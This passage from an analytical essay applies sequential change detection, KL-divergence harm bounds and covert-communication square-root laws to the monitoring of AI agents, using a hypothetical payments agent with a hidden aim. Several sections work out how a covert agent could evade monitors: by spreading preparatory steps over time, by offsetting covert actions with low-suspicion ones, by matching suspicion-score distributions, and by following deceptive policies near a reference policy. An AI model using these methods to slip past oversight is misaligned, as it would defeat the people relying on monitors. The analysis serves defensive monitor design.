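Transient change detection replaces the average delay with a deadline. *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2012) studies a change that lasts for a known, finite time, and treats an alarm raised after the change has ended as a "latent" detection. *Sequential detection of transient changes in stochastic-dynamical systems* (Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2015) applies the idea to attacks on infrastructure, and calls the mean delay "unacceptable for safety-critical applications" because it mixes timely alarms with late ones. A late alarm counts as a miss, and the exact delay of a timely alarm makes no difference.

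The defender first chooses a deadline of L observations based on how serious an undetected attack would be. The defender then tries to minimise the worst-case probability of missing that deadline, while keeping the probability of a false alarm in any window of m observations below a limit α. This limit is stricter than a requirement on γ, because the average interval between false alarms can be long even when the risk in a particular window is high.

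The test case is a small water network. An attacker steals 0.2 cubic metres of water per second from a reservoir, turns off a pump and alters sensor readings to hide the theft. The deadline for detection is 8 observations, or 13.3 minutes, by which time the attacker has taken about 160 cubic metres. The resulting detection rule, the finite moving average test, is very simple. It adds up the evidence in the last L observations and compares the total with a threshold. In simulations, it missed fewer attacks than a CUSUM restricted to a recent window, at the same false-alarm probability.

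The rule depends on knowing the attack's profile, meaning its effect on the readings at each moment. Do and colleagues argue that this is realistic for some equipment, because a constant-speed pump is either on or off and engineers can calculate the effect. The payments company cannot similarly calculate what an agent's next eight actions would look like if the agent had a hidden aim. The method also missed more attacks when they were shorter than the designer had assumed.

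A limit on timely detection does carry over to agents, because it depends only on probabilities. Let a be the chance of a false alarm during L honest actions, and b the chance of an alarm within L actions of the start of misbehaviour. No way of processing the data can increase its KL divergence, so if b is larger than a,

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ L × D

Suppose the payments agent needs 20 actions to reach the harmful one, and the company tolerates one false alarm per 2,500 actions, or a false alarm in 0.8% of 20-action windows. If the agent changes permissions in 1 of every 20 actions, an alarm based on the frequency of those changes can catch at most 44% of attacks in time. If the agent cuts them to 1 in 50, the limit falls to 13%.

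The shortest possible deadline is a single observation. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, show that the best rule for this case is the Shewhart test, which judges each observation separately. With γ = 1,000,000, the test can flag only one honest observation in a million. If the noise is Gaussian and the harmful act shifts the observation by one standard deviation, the test catches it about 0.009% of the time. A shift of three standard deviations raises this to about 4%, and a shift of five to about 60%.

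The payments agent's permission changes show the problem in a discrete setting. The monitor is allowed one false alarm per 2,500 actions, so it can flag 0.04% of honest actions. Permission changes make up 0.5% of honest actions, so even if every false alarm falls on one, the monitor can flag only 8% of them. If the irreversible act is a permission change that looks just like the honest ones, the monitor misses it 92% of the time.

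For longer deadlines, Tajer and Heydari's optimal rule combines the evidence for every possible starting point within the window. Its threshold changes with the recent data, because a promising run of evidence can make it worth waiting for one more observation. A constant threshold becomes nearly optimal once the window is long compared with Lorden's ratio, log γ / D, so the ratio also indicates how much warning a defender needs for reliable detection.

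*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) defines latency as the delay that an alarm exceeds only with some small chosen probability, and limits the chance of any false alarm during the whole run. A CUSUM with a constant threshold is certain to give a false alarm eventually, so the paper raises the threshold with the logarithm of the elapsed time. If the payments company allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole deployment, one version of the formula would set the threshold at about 21 after the first week and 29 after a working year, compared with a threshold of log γ = 7.8 for one false alarm a week.

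Researchers have begun to measure when monitors of AI agents raise alarms. *StepShield* (2026) contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, based on 127 real security incidents, with each step labeled. Its early-intervention score gives no credit for an alarm that fires before the agent has done anything wrong. A monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the bad runs but scored 0.23 for early intervention, while alarms at random times scored 0.24. Most of the monitor's alerts fired on harmless code before the violation. A monitor with a high detection rate can therefore be useless for stopping an agent at the right moment.

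### Checks before execution

A check before execution avoids the delay problem because the action doesn't run until the check is finished. The AI company Anthropic offers such a check for its coding agent in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A classifier reviews tool calls for actions such as mass deletion of files or theft of sensitive data. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and after a block the agent has to try a different approach. Anthropic lets a fixed list of read-only tools, such as those for reading files and searching text, run without review.

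The relevant error rates are the share of harmful actions the check lets through and the share of honest actions it blocks. The technology blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Honest actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
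| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full check blocks about one-twentieth as many honest actions as the first stage alone, but it lets through roughly three times as many harmful ones. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These tests also don't show how the check would perform against an agent that tailored its actions to the classifier.

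At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the payments agent would have 2 honest actions blocked a day, or 10 a week. The company had allowed for one false alarm a week. But a false block may be much less disruptive than a false alarm if the agent can find another way to do the job without help. It is more disruptive when a person has to step in. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, Auto Mode returns to manual approval if too many blocks accumulate.

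The check should be stricter for actions that could do more harm. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, H is the loss it would cause and B is the cost of a false block, blocking is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)B. Suppose a false block costs $25 of an engineer's time. If a leak of the customer table would cost $5 million, the company should block any action with more than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing one. For an action that could do only $500 of damage, the threshold is about 5%. A suspicion score that measures only evidence of bad intent is not enough to set these thresholds, because it leaves out H.

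The company could hold every permission change until a person approves it. If 1 in 200 actions is an honest permission change, this would mean 12 or 13 approvals a week, and someone would review every permission change instead of the 8% that a weekly false-alarm budget allows. But people may not read the requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the low rejection rate alone does not prove carelessness.

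A direct test gives stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, human testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while a classifier stopped 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If these second-hand figures are right, an approval step protects the company only when requests are rare enough for people to keep reading them.

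### When preparation gives enough warning

Defenders of after-the-fact alarms can reply that most serious harms take more than one act. Before copying the customer table, the payments agent had to give the backup account access, add a storage destination and shorten log retention. None of these steps caused loss, and each gave the monitor some evidence. If preparation produces enough evidence, the alarm can fire before the irreversible act.

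The amount of evidence the agent produces depends on how often honest work includes the same steps. Suppose the agent needs an average of four extra permission changes and can spread them over any period. This table gives the expected total evidence, the KL divergence per action multiplied by the number of actions. An alarm with γ = 2,500 needs a total of about 7.8.

| Period | If honest work includes such a change in 1 of 200 actions | If honest work includes one in 100,000 actions |
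|---|---|---|
| 40 actions | 9.0 | 33 |
| One day (500 actions) | 2.2 | 23 |
| One week (2,500 actions) | 0.58 | 16 |
| Four weeks (10,000 actions) | 0.16 | 11 |

When the preparatory steps are common in honest work, the reply holds only against an agent that takes them quickly. Four ordinary permission changes spread over a week leave almost no statistical trace. Waiting also doesn't reduce the harm an agent can do through a single act, whereas a covert attacker on a plant does less damage per step as its deviation shrinks. Spreading the steps out helps much less when they are very rare in honest work, and even four weeks of preparation would be expected to trigger the alarm.

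The same action can fall in either column, depending on how much detail the monitor uses. "Changes a permission" is common, but "gives the backup account access to the customer table" may almost never occur. A monitor that uses the details of each command therefore gives much more warning than one that only counts types of action. The second column also assumes a reliable estimate of a 1 in 100,000 frequency, which takes several hundred thousand honest actions to establish.

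An alarm also has to leave time for someone to respond. At 500 actions in an eight-hour day, the payments agent takes about one action a minute, so it takes about 30 more actions while an engineer spends half an hour investigating. Unless the alarm pauses the agent automatically, it has to come at least that many actions before the harm.

The company could combine the two methods by checking each action more strictly when more evidence has accumulated. In the CUSUM worked by hand, G had reached 6 before the agent tried to start the backup job. If the job had looked harmless and scored only 1, G would have fallen to 4 and the alarm would not have fired. A rule that holds any data transfer for approval when G is already above 5 would still have stopped the job.

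## How much harm one action can do within a stealth budget

Bai and colleagues prove an upper bound on harm that applies only to Gaussian residuals and squared error. A more general inequality holds for any kind of data and any measure of harm, so it can be used to bound the harm that the same stealth budget allows for both a thermometer and an agent that might delete a database.

### A ceiling for any kind of harm

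Let P be the distribution of actions when the agent is honest and Q the distribution under attack. H is the harm an action does, and E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. For every positive number λ,

E_Q[H] ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λH)] ) / λ

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) credits the formula behind this to Donsker and Varadhan, who published it in 1975. *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (2020) describes how statisticians use it when they trust a baseline model and know only how far the true distribution might be from it in KL divergence.

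The proof is short. Take the honest distribution and tilt it towards harm by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(λH), then rescale so that the probabilities add to 1. The KL divergence between Q and this tilted distribution works out to

KL(Q‖P) − λ E_Q[H] + log E_P[exp(λH)]

A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when Q is the tilted distribution, so tilting is the attacker's best plan. The inequality holds for every λ, so the defender can pick the λ that gives the lowest upper bound.

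The attacker's budget appears only in the first term. The second term depends on how often honest behaviour causes harm of each size, and it can be infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme values are common enough under P (a "heavy-tailed" distribution, like the 1/M⁴ example earlier), the average has no upper limit, however small the budget. If they are rare enough, the average approaches its honest value as the budget shrinks. The paper is about the reward scores used to train language models, but its theorems apply to any numerical quantity, including harm.

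For the thermometer, let r be a healthy residual scaled to have variance 1, and let the harm be r². Then E_P[exp(λr²)] = 1/√(1 − 2λ) for λ < ½. With a budget of 0.01 nats per step (nats are the units of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the best λ is about 0.088 and the ceiling is 1.21, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' theorem.

Now suppose that one rare action causes a loss L and every other action causes none. If an honest agent takes the rare action with probability p, the second term is log(1 − p + p exp(λL)). Writing θ for λL turns the ceiling into

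L × (ε + log(1 − p + p exp(θ))) / θ

The best θ doesn't depend on the loss L, so the ceiling is L times a number fixed by ε and p. A thermometer attacker who wants a larger error has to produce a larger residual, which is stronger evidence of an attack. But deleting a database leaves the same evidence whether the database is worth $1,000 or $10 million.

### A deletion with probability one in a million

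The number that multiplies L is the highest probability q that the attacker can give the rare action while satisfying

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε

Suppose honest agents delete a production database with probability one in a million per step, and the budget is again 0.01. Trying q = 0.00157, the first term is 0.00157 × log 1,570 = 0.01155 and the second is about −0.00157, for a total of 0.00998. The exact limit is 0.001572, or about 0.0016. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one deletion is

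1 − (1 − 0.001572)^1000 = 1 − 0.207 = 79%

An honest agent's probability of at least one deletion in 1,000 actions is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or 0.1%. The same budget that raises the variance of the residual by about a fifth multiplies the probability of deletion per action by nearly 1,600.

*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) proves that, as the budget ε shrinks, the extra harm approaches √(2ε) times the standard deviation of harm in honest behaviour. For the thermometer, this square-root rule gives the 2√ε approximation, which works well at this budget. For the deletion, it gives 0.00014 L, about one-eleventh of the true ceiling, so a defender who relied on it would underestimate the possible harm. The rule works only when ε is small compared with p, and here ε is 10,000 times p.

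The two attacks also produce evidence at different times. A thermometer attack leaves a little evidence in every residual, on average. Under the deletion attack, each ordinary action lowers the log-likelihood ratio by 0.0016 and the deletion raises it by 7.4, so a CUSUM stays at zero until the database is gone. With a threshold of 7, it would detect every deletion and give one false alarm per million honest steps. That is excellent by the usual measures, but an alarm based on completed actions would always come too late to prevent the deletion.

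The 79% figure assumes a limit of 0.01 nats on the divergence at each step. If the limit instead applies to the average over 1,000 steps, the total allowed is 10 nats, and the agent can make the deletion certain. It picks one step at random, deletes the database then, and behaves honestly at all the others. Its run looks almost exactly like an honest run with an accidental deletion. About 1 in 1,000 honest runs contain such a deletion, so the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is below the 10 allowed.

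Making deletions rarer in honest work helps less than one might expect. The last column shows how many steps it takes before an average budget of 0.01 per step allows one deletion with certainty.

| Honest probability per step | Highest probability under attack | Chance of deletion in 1,000 steps, capped at every step | Steps until one deletion can be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0038 | 98% | 340 |
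| 1 in a million | 0.0016 | 79% | 720 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00079 | 55% | 1,350 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00052 | 41% | 2,000 |

Going from one in a million to one in a trillion cuts the chance over 1,000 steps by only about half. The payments agent takes about four working days to complete 2,000 actions.

Some outputs are so improbable that the budget does restrain the attacker. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model scored highly and found a string that an ordinary chat model would produce with probability of about e^(−1340). A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats from the original. With a budget of 0.01 nats, it could produce the string about once in 130,000 attempts. But an agent that wants to delete a database can do so with the same ordinary command an engineer would use.

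### An attacker who needs one success

In the limiting case, honest agents never take the harmful action, so p is zero. The KL divergence is then infinite for any q above zero, and no finite budget allows the action. A rule that flags the action never raises a false alarm and never misses it. A monitor that can hold the action before it runs can therefore block it without interfering with honest agents, but a monitor that reads a log detects it only after the loss has occurred.

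The inequality limits harm only when the attacker stays within the stealth budget. Someone stealing water from a reservoir has to stay within it because discovery ends the theft, but an agent whose only goal is a single deletion loses nothing if it is discovered a second later. An agent with further plans would still have reason to avoid detection, so the budget might restrain some agents in practice. That depends on the agent's goals, however, and the theorem cannot guarantee it.

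Bai and colleagues measure both stealth and damage as long-run averages, which hide the harm from a single action. An agent that deletes the database at its first step and then works honestly forever uses log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, once. Averaged over a growing number of steps, both this amount and the damage from the deletion fall towards zero, so the agent satisfies a long-run stealth budget of any positive size. A theorem stated in these averages would still hold for the agent, but it would not protect the database's owner.

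A budget for the whole run is much stricter. If the agent has 0.01 nats for all 1,000 steps, its chance of deleting the database is at most 0.8%. Khazraei and colleagues' cap on a detector's advantage is looser. With that cap at 0.1, an agent could delete the database in one run out of ten and stay honest in the rest. Its expected harm would be about a tenth of L, so the ceiling would still grow with L.

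Stealth can also be measured with Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that the KL-based formula gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities and averages, but uses Rényi divergence for rare events, as does *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018). Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio, rather than the average of its logarithm as KL does, so a rare action with a huge ratio counts for much more. With a budget of 0.01 in this measure, the deletion probability can rise only to 0.0001 per step, or about 10% over 1,000 steps. At infinite order, which limits the largest ratio, it barely rises.

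Nothing forces an attacker to stay within a Rényi divergence budget. An attacker who fears the alarm keeps KL divergence low because the alarm's speed depends on it. The extra evidence that Rényi divergence counts arrives with the harmful action itself, such as a deletion.

The company also can't easily show that p is tiny. To be 95% confident that honest agents delete a database less than once in a million steps, it needs to observe about 3 million of their steps without a deletion. At 500 steps a day, one agent would need 24 working years to take that many.

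### Single switching commands in power systems

One command can do great harm in cyber-physical systems, as it can with AI agents. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by operating a circuit breaker. According to MuckRock's *Aurora*, the generator weighed 27 tons, and the test took three minutes after almost a year of planning.

A generator on a grid turns in step with the grid's alternating voltage. An attacker can open the breaker between them, wait for the generator to drift out of step, and close the breaker again. The grid then wrenches the shaft back into step. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, reports that the torque was up to five times its normal level and that the engine could only be scrapped. Ordinary generator protection needs about 15 cycles of the voltage, a quarter of a second,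 to react and block reclosing, but Bernabeu and Katiraei (2011) note in *Aurora Vulnerability* that an attacker can open and reclose a breaker in 10 to 15.

The linear model can't represent a command to open a breaker, because it keeps the matrices F, G and C fixed and opening a breaker changes them. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that a switching error can produce the same condition, so its probability under honest operation isn't zero either.

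Still, the test is a weaker example of a one-success attack than its fame suggests. Zeller counts more than a dozen jolts before smoke filled the room. Vibration switches might have stopped the engine after an early jolt, but the demonstration had none. The unit's rubber coupling absorbed some of the shock, however, so a more rigid machine might have failed sooner. Accounts differ on how much protection the team had to defeat. Zeller writes that it disabled the synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step, while Control Global's *18 years later* says the team did not compromise the relays and used their existing settings.

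An accident in Canada involved the same physics on a much larger machine. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a crew twice connected a 526 MVA hydroelectric generator to the grid exactly out of phase in December 2021, because an installer had reversed the wiring of a small transformer. Several protective functions on the generator picked up the disturbance, but none tripped, and the crew realised the mistake only after the second event, when they looked at the recorded currents. The torque reached about four times the machine's rating. Extensive tests found no damage, although the engineers could not say how much of the machine's life the two events had used up.

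The generator survived because its electrical properties limit the torque a bad connection can produce. Nagpal and colleagues estimate this torque from the angle between the two voltages. Their formula gives 0.9 times the rated torque at 10 degrees, a peak of 6.9 times at 120 degrees, and 5.3 times at 180 degrees. Industry standards require a generator to withstand a short circuit at its terminals, which in this machine produces about 5.5 times the rated torque. A single discrete command can therefore badly damage physical equipment, but engineers can calculate the worst case and partly design for it. A shell command that deletes a database has no such limit unless someone builds one.

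### Limits on loss that restore a ceiling

Suppose no single action can cost more than c. The heavy-tail problem then disappears, and engineers can bound the harm without knowing how often honest agents take each dangerous action. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) bounds the second term of the inequality for a capped quantity. Choosing the best λ in that bound gives

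extra harm per step ≤ σ√(2ε) + cε

where σ is the standard deviation of harm in honest work. For the one-in-a-million deletion, this comes to about 1% of the cap, roughly six times the exact ceiling. If the engineers don't know σ either, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits the extra harm at ε = 0.01 to about 7% of c. These are loose limits, but they don't require 24 years of records.

A cap on the loss from each action can also make alarms useful again, because the attacker must then succeed many times to do serious harm. Suppose the payments company caps the loss at $1,000 per action, and honest agents cause such a loss once in 10,000 actions. With a budget of 0.01, an attacking agent can raise this rate to 38 in 10,000. Each harmful action then adds 3.6 to the evidence. An alarm with a threshold of 7.8, which gives about one false alarm a week, would fire after three or four harmful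 actions, when the company had lost a few thousand dollars.

Backups limit the loss from destruction. If losing the production database would cost the company $2 million, the 79% chance of deletion means an expected loss of about $1.6 million. A tested backup doesn't change that chance, but it might reduce the loss to $20,000 in downtime and missing transactions, for an expected loss of about $16,000. This protection fails if the agent can delete the backups first, so they have to be stored under an account it cannot use.

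Reversible operations leave time to respond to an alarm. If a deleted database stays recoverable for seven days, the 7.4 nats of evidence from the deletion arrive a week before the loss becomes permanent. An alarm that would otherwise come too late then prevents nearly all of the harm, provided someone responds within the week and the agent cannot shorten the waiting period. An action that honest agents never take becomes the easiest to handle, because an alarm for it is never false.

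Power engineers use a similar delay. In *Myth or Reality* (2011), Zeller recommends a pause before a breaker can close, so that the slower protection has time to act. He warns that an attacker can get around this delay by opening one breaker and closing a parallel one. For the same reason, the payments company would have to apply its waiting period to every way the agent can destroy data, including overwriting a table or letting its storage expire.

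Zeller's main recommendation is a synchronism check on every breaker that can join two parts of the grid. The check can detect a bad angle and block closing within 3 cycles, a twentieth of a second. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Detection of Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues also check commands before they take effect, in their case on a surgical robot. An altered command could jerk the robot's arm a few millimetres in a couple of milliseconds. Their software predicts the arm's next position from each command before the motors receive it, and must do so within a 1-millisecond control cycle. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a dry run that counts the rows a command would delete.

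A check of this kind needs its own source of information. At BC Hydro, the automatic synchroniser, the manual display and the synchronism check all took their reference voltage from the same miswired transformer, so all three indicated a perfect match. Zeller suggests a second relay with a separate password, a different location and no communications link.

Backups and waiting periods don't address the payments company's original worry, because the company cannot make a copied customer table secret again. Narrow permissions have to cap that harm instead. Suppose the table holds a million records and a leak would cost $5 for each. If the backup agent's account can read at most 1,000 records a day, the agent can cause no more than $5,000 of damage a day, whether it hides or not, and would need 1,000 days to copy the whole table. The limit has to cover the day's total as well as each query,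 or the agent could send more queries. Zeller's relays apply the same precaution by counting how many close commands arrive within a fixed period. But a backup job has to copy the whole table, so the company would need to give that step to a fixed program and let the agent change only the program's schedule and settings, with the destination locked.

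## When covert behaviour can be indistinguishable in a discrete action space

A detector can accuse an honest agent or miss a dishonest one. If it ignores the data and accuses 30% of agents at random, it misses 70% of the dishonest ones, and its two error rates sum to 1. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use the standard result that the best possible detector gets this sum down to 1 − V. Here V is the total variation distance between the honest distribution p and the dishonest distribution q:

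V = ½ Σ |q(a) − p(a)|

"No detector can tell" therefore means V is zero, or so small that the best detector barely beats guessing. A stealth budget caps D, the KL divergence between everything the detector sees with and without the covert behaviour. This also limits V, which is at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02 for a whole run, the detector's false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 0.9.

### Actions that honest agents never take

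With Gaussian noise, any thermometer reading could occur without an attack, so no single reading can prove one. Discrete actions may lack this property, called absolute continuity. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) defines a distribution q as absolutely continuous with respect to p if every outcome with probability zero under p also has probability zero under q.

If the payments company's honest agents never delete an audit log, an agent that deletes one identifies itself at once. The KL divergence is infinite, as it was for a database deletion that honest agents never make. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, conclude that someone sending a covert message should never use a symbol that couldn't appear without a message. They mention that covert communication is impossible over a channel that delivers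 each symbol either correctly or as a blank, because one message symbol that gets through proves that a message was sent. A monitoring log that loses entries at random would hide a dishonest agent just as poorly.

Detection can still fail when the divergence is infinite. If the agent deletes the audit log in 1 run in 100, V is 0.01 and the best detector's error rates sum to 0.99.

### The square-root law

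An action can blend in if honest agents sometimes take it, or if the monitor sometimes confuses it with an honest one. The theory of covert communication measures how much blending is possible. A sender, Alice, either stays silent or sends a message to Bob over a noisy channel, while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to tell whether she is sending. Bash and colleagues proved that with Gaussian noise Alice can covertly send about √n bits in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't reliably decode the message. Bloch proved similar laws for discrete symbols, as did Wang and colleagues.

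The square root comes from the shape of KL divergence. Suppose a small fraction μ of Alice's symbols are covert and the rest are silent. Then

D per step ≈ (μ²/2) Σ (q(z) − p(z))² / p(z)

where p(z) is the probability that Willie observes z after a silent symbol, and q(z) the probability after a covert one. To keep the total over n steps within a fixed budget, μ has to shrink like 1/√n. The number of covert symbols, nμ, then grows like √n.

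Suppose the payments agent takes only ordinary steps and covert steps, and the monitor either flags each one or doesn't. The monitor flags 90% of covert steps and mistakenly flags 10% of ordinary ones. With a budget of 0.02 for the whole run, the formula allows 7.5 covert steps in 10,000 actions. An honest agent would collect 1,000 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the covert steps add 6. In a million actions, the agent can take 75 covert steps, which add 60 flags when the standard deviation is 300. At the original rate, it would have taken 750 covert steps and collected 600 extra flags, two standard deviations above the honest average.

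The agent can take more covert steps when the monitor is noisier. In 10,000 actions, it could take about 2 if the monitor's error rates were 1%, and 49 if they were 40%. For Alice the effect is more complicated, because noise also garbles what Bob receives. Wang and colleagues find that on this kind of channel her message can be longest when the error rate is 8.3%. The payments agent only has to complete the covert steps, so it doesn't need a receiver like Bob or the secret codebook that Alice and Bob share.

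The law therefore offers little protection when one covert act is enough to cause harm. In this example, the budget allows one covert step over about 180 actions, roughly a third of the agent's working day.

The same mathematics applies to residuals. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a warden who subtracts everything predictable from the signal and tests what remains, much as a Kalman filter does. A covert signal with total budget δ can raise the residual's variance by a fraction of about 2√(δ/n). This is the 2√ε from Bai and colleagues' ceiling, with the budget spread evenly over n steps. The covert adversary's damage against a CUSUM follows the same pattern, growing like √γ. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that if the noise varies over time, Alice should put more of her signal into the steps when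 the residual is noisier.

### Offsetting covert steps with harmless ones

The square-root law fails if the agent can offset its covert steps with steps that the monitor flags less often than ordinary work. Suppose the payments agent can take steps, such as reading a short file, that the monitor flags only 2% of the time. If 1 action in 11 is covert and the other 10 are of this kind, the monitor flags exactly 10% of all actions, the same rate as for ordinary work. The KL divergence between this stream of flags and the ordinary one is zero, however long the run lasts.

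Wang and colleagues call the silent symbol redundant when a mixture of other symbols can reproduce its effect on the observations. They prove that the length of a covert message can then grow in proportion to n. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, work out when such a mixture exists. If the warden sees only a yes-or-no signal, the silent symbol's "yes" rate must lie between the lowest and highest rates of the other symbols. The condition is harder to meet when there are more possible observations, but easier when there are more kinds of input than output. A second sender can help because the two can combine their symbols.

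An integer suspicion score from 0 to 10 has only 11 values, while an agent can choose among thousands of kinds of action. A covert agent may therefore be able to match the scores of honest behaviour exactly, though this isn't guaranteed. The match would deceive only a detector that receives only the scores. Someone who read the commands would notice that the agent kept reading short files and never moved the backup.

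More simply, the agent could offset each covert permission change by skipping an honest one. Honest work includes a permission change in 1 of every 200 actions, so the agent could make up to 50 covert changes in 10,000 actions without altering the count, provided the backup job can do without the honest ones.

Uncertainty about honest behaviour has a similar effect. Lau (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, describes an earlier finding that a sender can beat the square-root law if the warden is unsure how strong his own noise is. Lau objects that this result considers only the worst case for the warden, and gets significantly different answers by accounting for the probability of each noise level. Ahmadi and colleagues restrict their theorem to a residual with known variance. If the payments company knows only that honest agents get flagged between 10% and 11% of the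 time, an agent that would normally be flagged 10% of the time can take 125 covert steps per 10,000 actions and still be flagged no more than 11% of the time. Such uncertainty is hard to remove when honest behaviour shifts from month to month.

| Actions | Covert steps among ordinary ones, budget 0.02 | Covert steps if the honest flag rate is uncertain by one percentage point | Covert steps offset by tidy ones |
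|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 125 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 75 | 12,500 | 90,909 |

### Deceptive policies and reference policies

So far each action has been a separate draw, but an agent's actions also change its situation, and what counts as normal depends on the situation. A Markov decision process represents this with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A supervisor gives the agent a reference policy, which specifies how likely each action should be in each state, but the agent has its own goal. Its best deceptive policy reaches that goal with at least some chosen probability while minimising the KL divergence of its distribution over paths from that of the reference policy. Finding this policy is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

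One test case is a 20-by-20 grid in which each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and slips in another direction otherwise. The supervisor wants the agent to visit a yellow square and then a green one. The agent's goal is to reach a red square with probability 0.3, which the reference policy would reach by accident only 3 times in 100,000. The best deceptive policy follows the reference policy until it reaches the yellow square, then tries to go right instead of left. On the right-hand side of the grid, the reference policy moves down, toward the red square, so the agent can cover part of the route by behaving exactly as an honest agent would.

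The KL divergence of this deception is 2.975 for the whole path. With a less restrictive reference policy, which reaches the red square by accident 0.7% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.899. The probabilities of reaching the red square account for 2.51 of the first figure and 0.88 of the second, so the agent's choice of route adds little evidence.

*Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Karabag and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to convert KL divergence, D, into a bound on error rates. The supervisor's two error rates must sum to at least ½e^(−D), a bound that remains useful when D is too large for the √(D/2) rule. This bound guarantees the agent a sum of only 0.03 for the restrictive policy, while the √(D/2) rule guarantees 0.33 for the looser one.

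Another test uses a street map of part of San Francisco, with a reference policy fitted to traffic data. The agent's goal is to pass the intersection with the most crime on at least 90% of its trips, compared with 28% for an average driver. The policy with the lowest KL divergence produces trips that resemble those of honest drivers who happened to pass that intersection unusually often. Policies that minimise two simpler measures of distance produce trips that resemble them less closely. But each simulation contains 100 trips, so a supervisor who counted visits to the intersection would see about 90 instead of the normal 28. The agent would escape suspicion only if the supervisor attributed that difference to chance.

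### Choosing a reference policy that makes deception costly

The supervisor can also choose the reference policy that makes the agent's best deception easiest to detect, as long as that policy still gets the supervisor's task done. Finding that policy is a much harder problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, and a search can stop at a policy that is only locally best.

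In a 4-by-4 grid, an agent wants to reach a red square with probability 0.3. After a few tens of rounds, a search settled on a reference policy that avoids the red squares. The agent's best deception then has a divergence of about 0.15. A single run is still weak evidence, because the error rates sum to at least 0.73. The supervisor would need about 50 runs to collect the 7.8 nats that the payments company's weekly alarm requires.

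Making the bad outcome as rare as possible gave an equally good reference policy on this grid and is much easier to compute, but it doesn't always give the best one. Suppose two bad outcomes both serve the agent, and its only way to guarantee one of them produces the first 40% of the time and the second 60%. One reference policy produces each outcome 15% of the time. Another produces the first 32% of the time and the second 8%. The second policy leads to a bad outcome more often, 40% of the time instead of 30%, but it makes the agent easier to detect. The divergence is 1.30 instead of 1.22 because the second policy rarely produces the outcome that the agent produces most often.

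In the grids, the supervisor sees which squares the agent visits but not which way it tried to move, so the agent can pass off a deliberate move as a slip. Patil and colleagues study a supervisor who sees the actions too. The total divergence is then the sum of the divergences between the agent's choices and the reference policy's, so slips no longer hide deviations. Patil and colleagues point out that in a world without chance events, a deviation can stay hidden only if the reference policy is random. Their formula implies the same for a world with chance events when the supervisor sees every action.

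Monitors of AI agents usually see the commands, so a covert agent relies on the variety in what honest agents do to avoid detection. A company can reduce that variety. If the payments company wrote out the exact commands for moving the backup, an honest agent would have zero probability of issuing any other command. But a company that can specify a job this completely has little need for an AI agent to do it.

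### Mimicry of system calls

The discrete version of this problem arose in computer security long before language models. Some intrusion detectors learned which short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) were normal for a program, and raised an alarm at unfamiliar ones. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed that an attacker could add calls with no effect to a harmful sequence so that every short stretch of it looked familiar. This worked partly because the detector checked only the order of the calls, not their arguments, such as which file a program opened.

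### What these results assume that language-model agents lack

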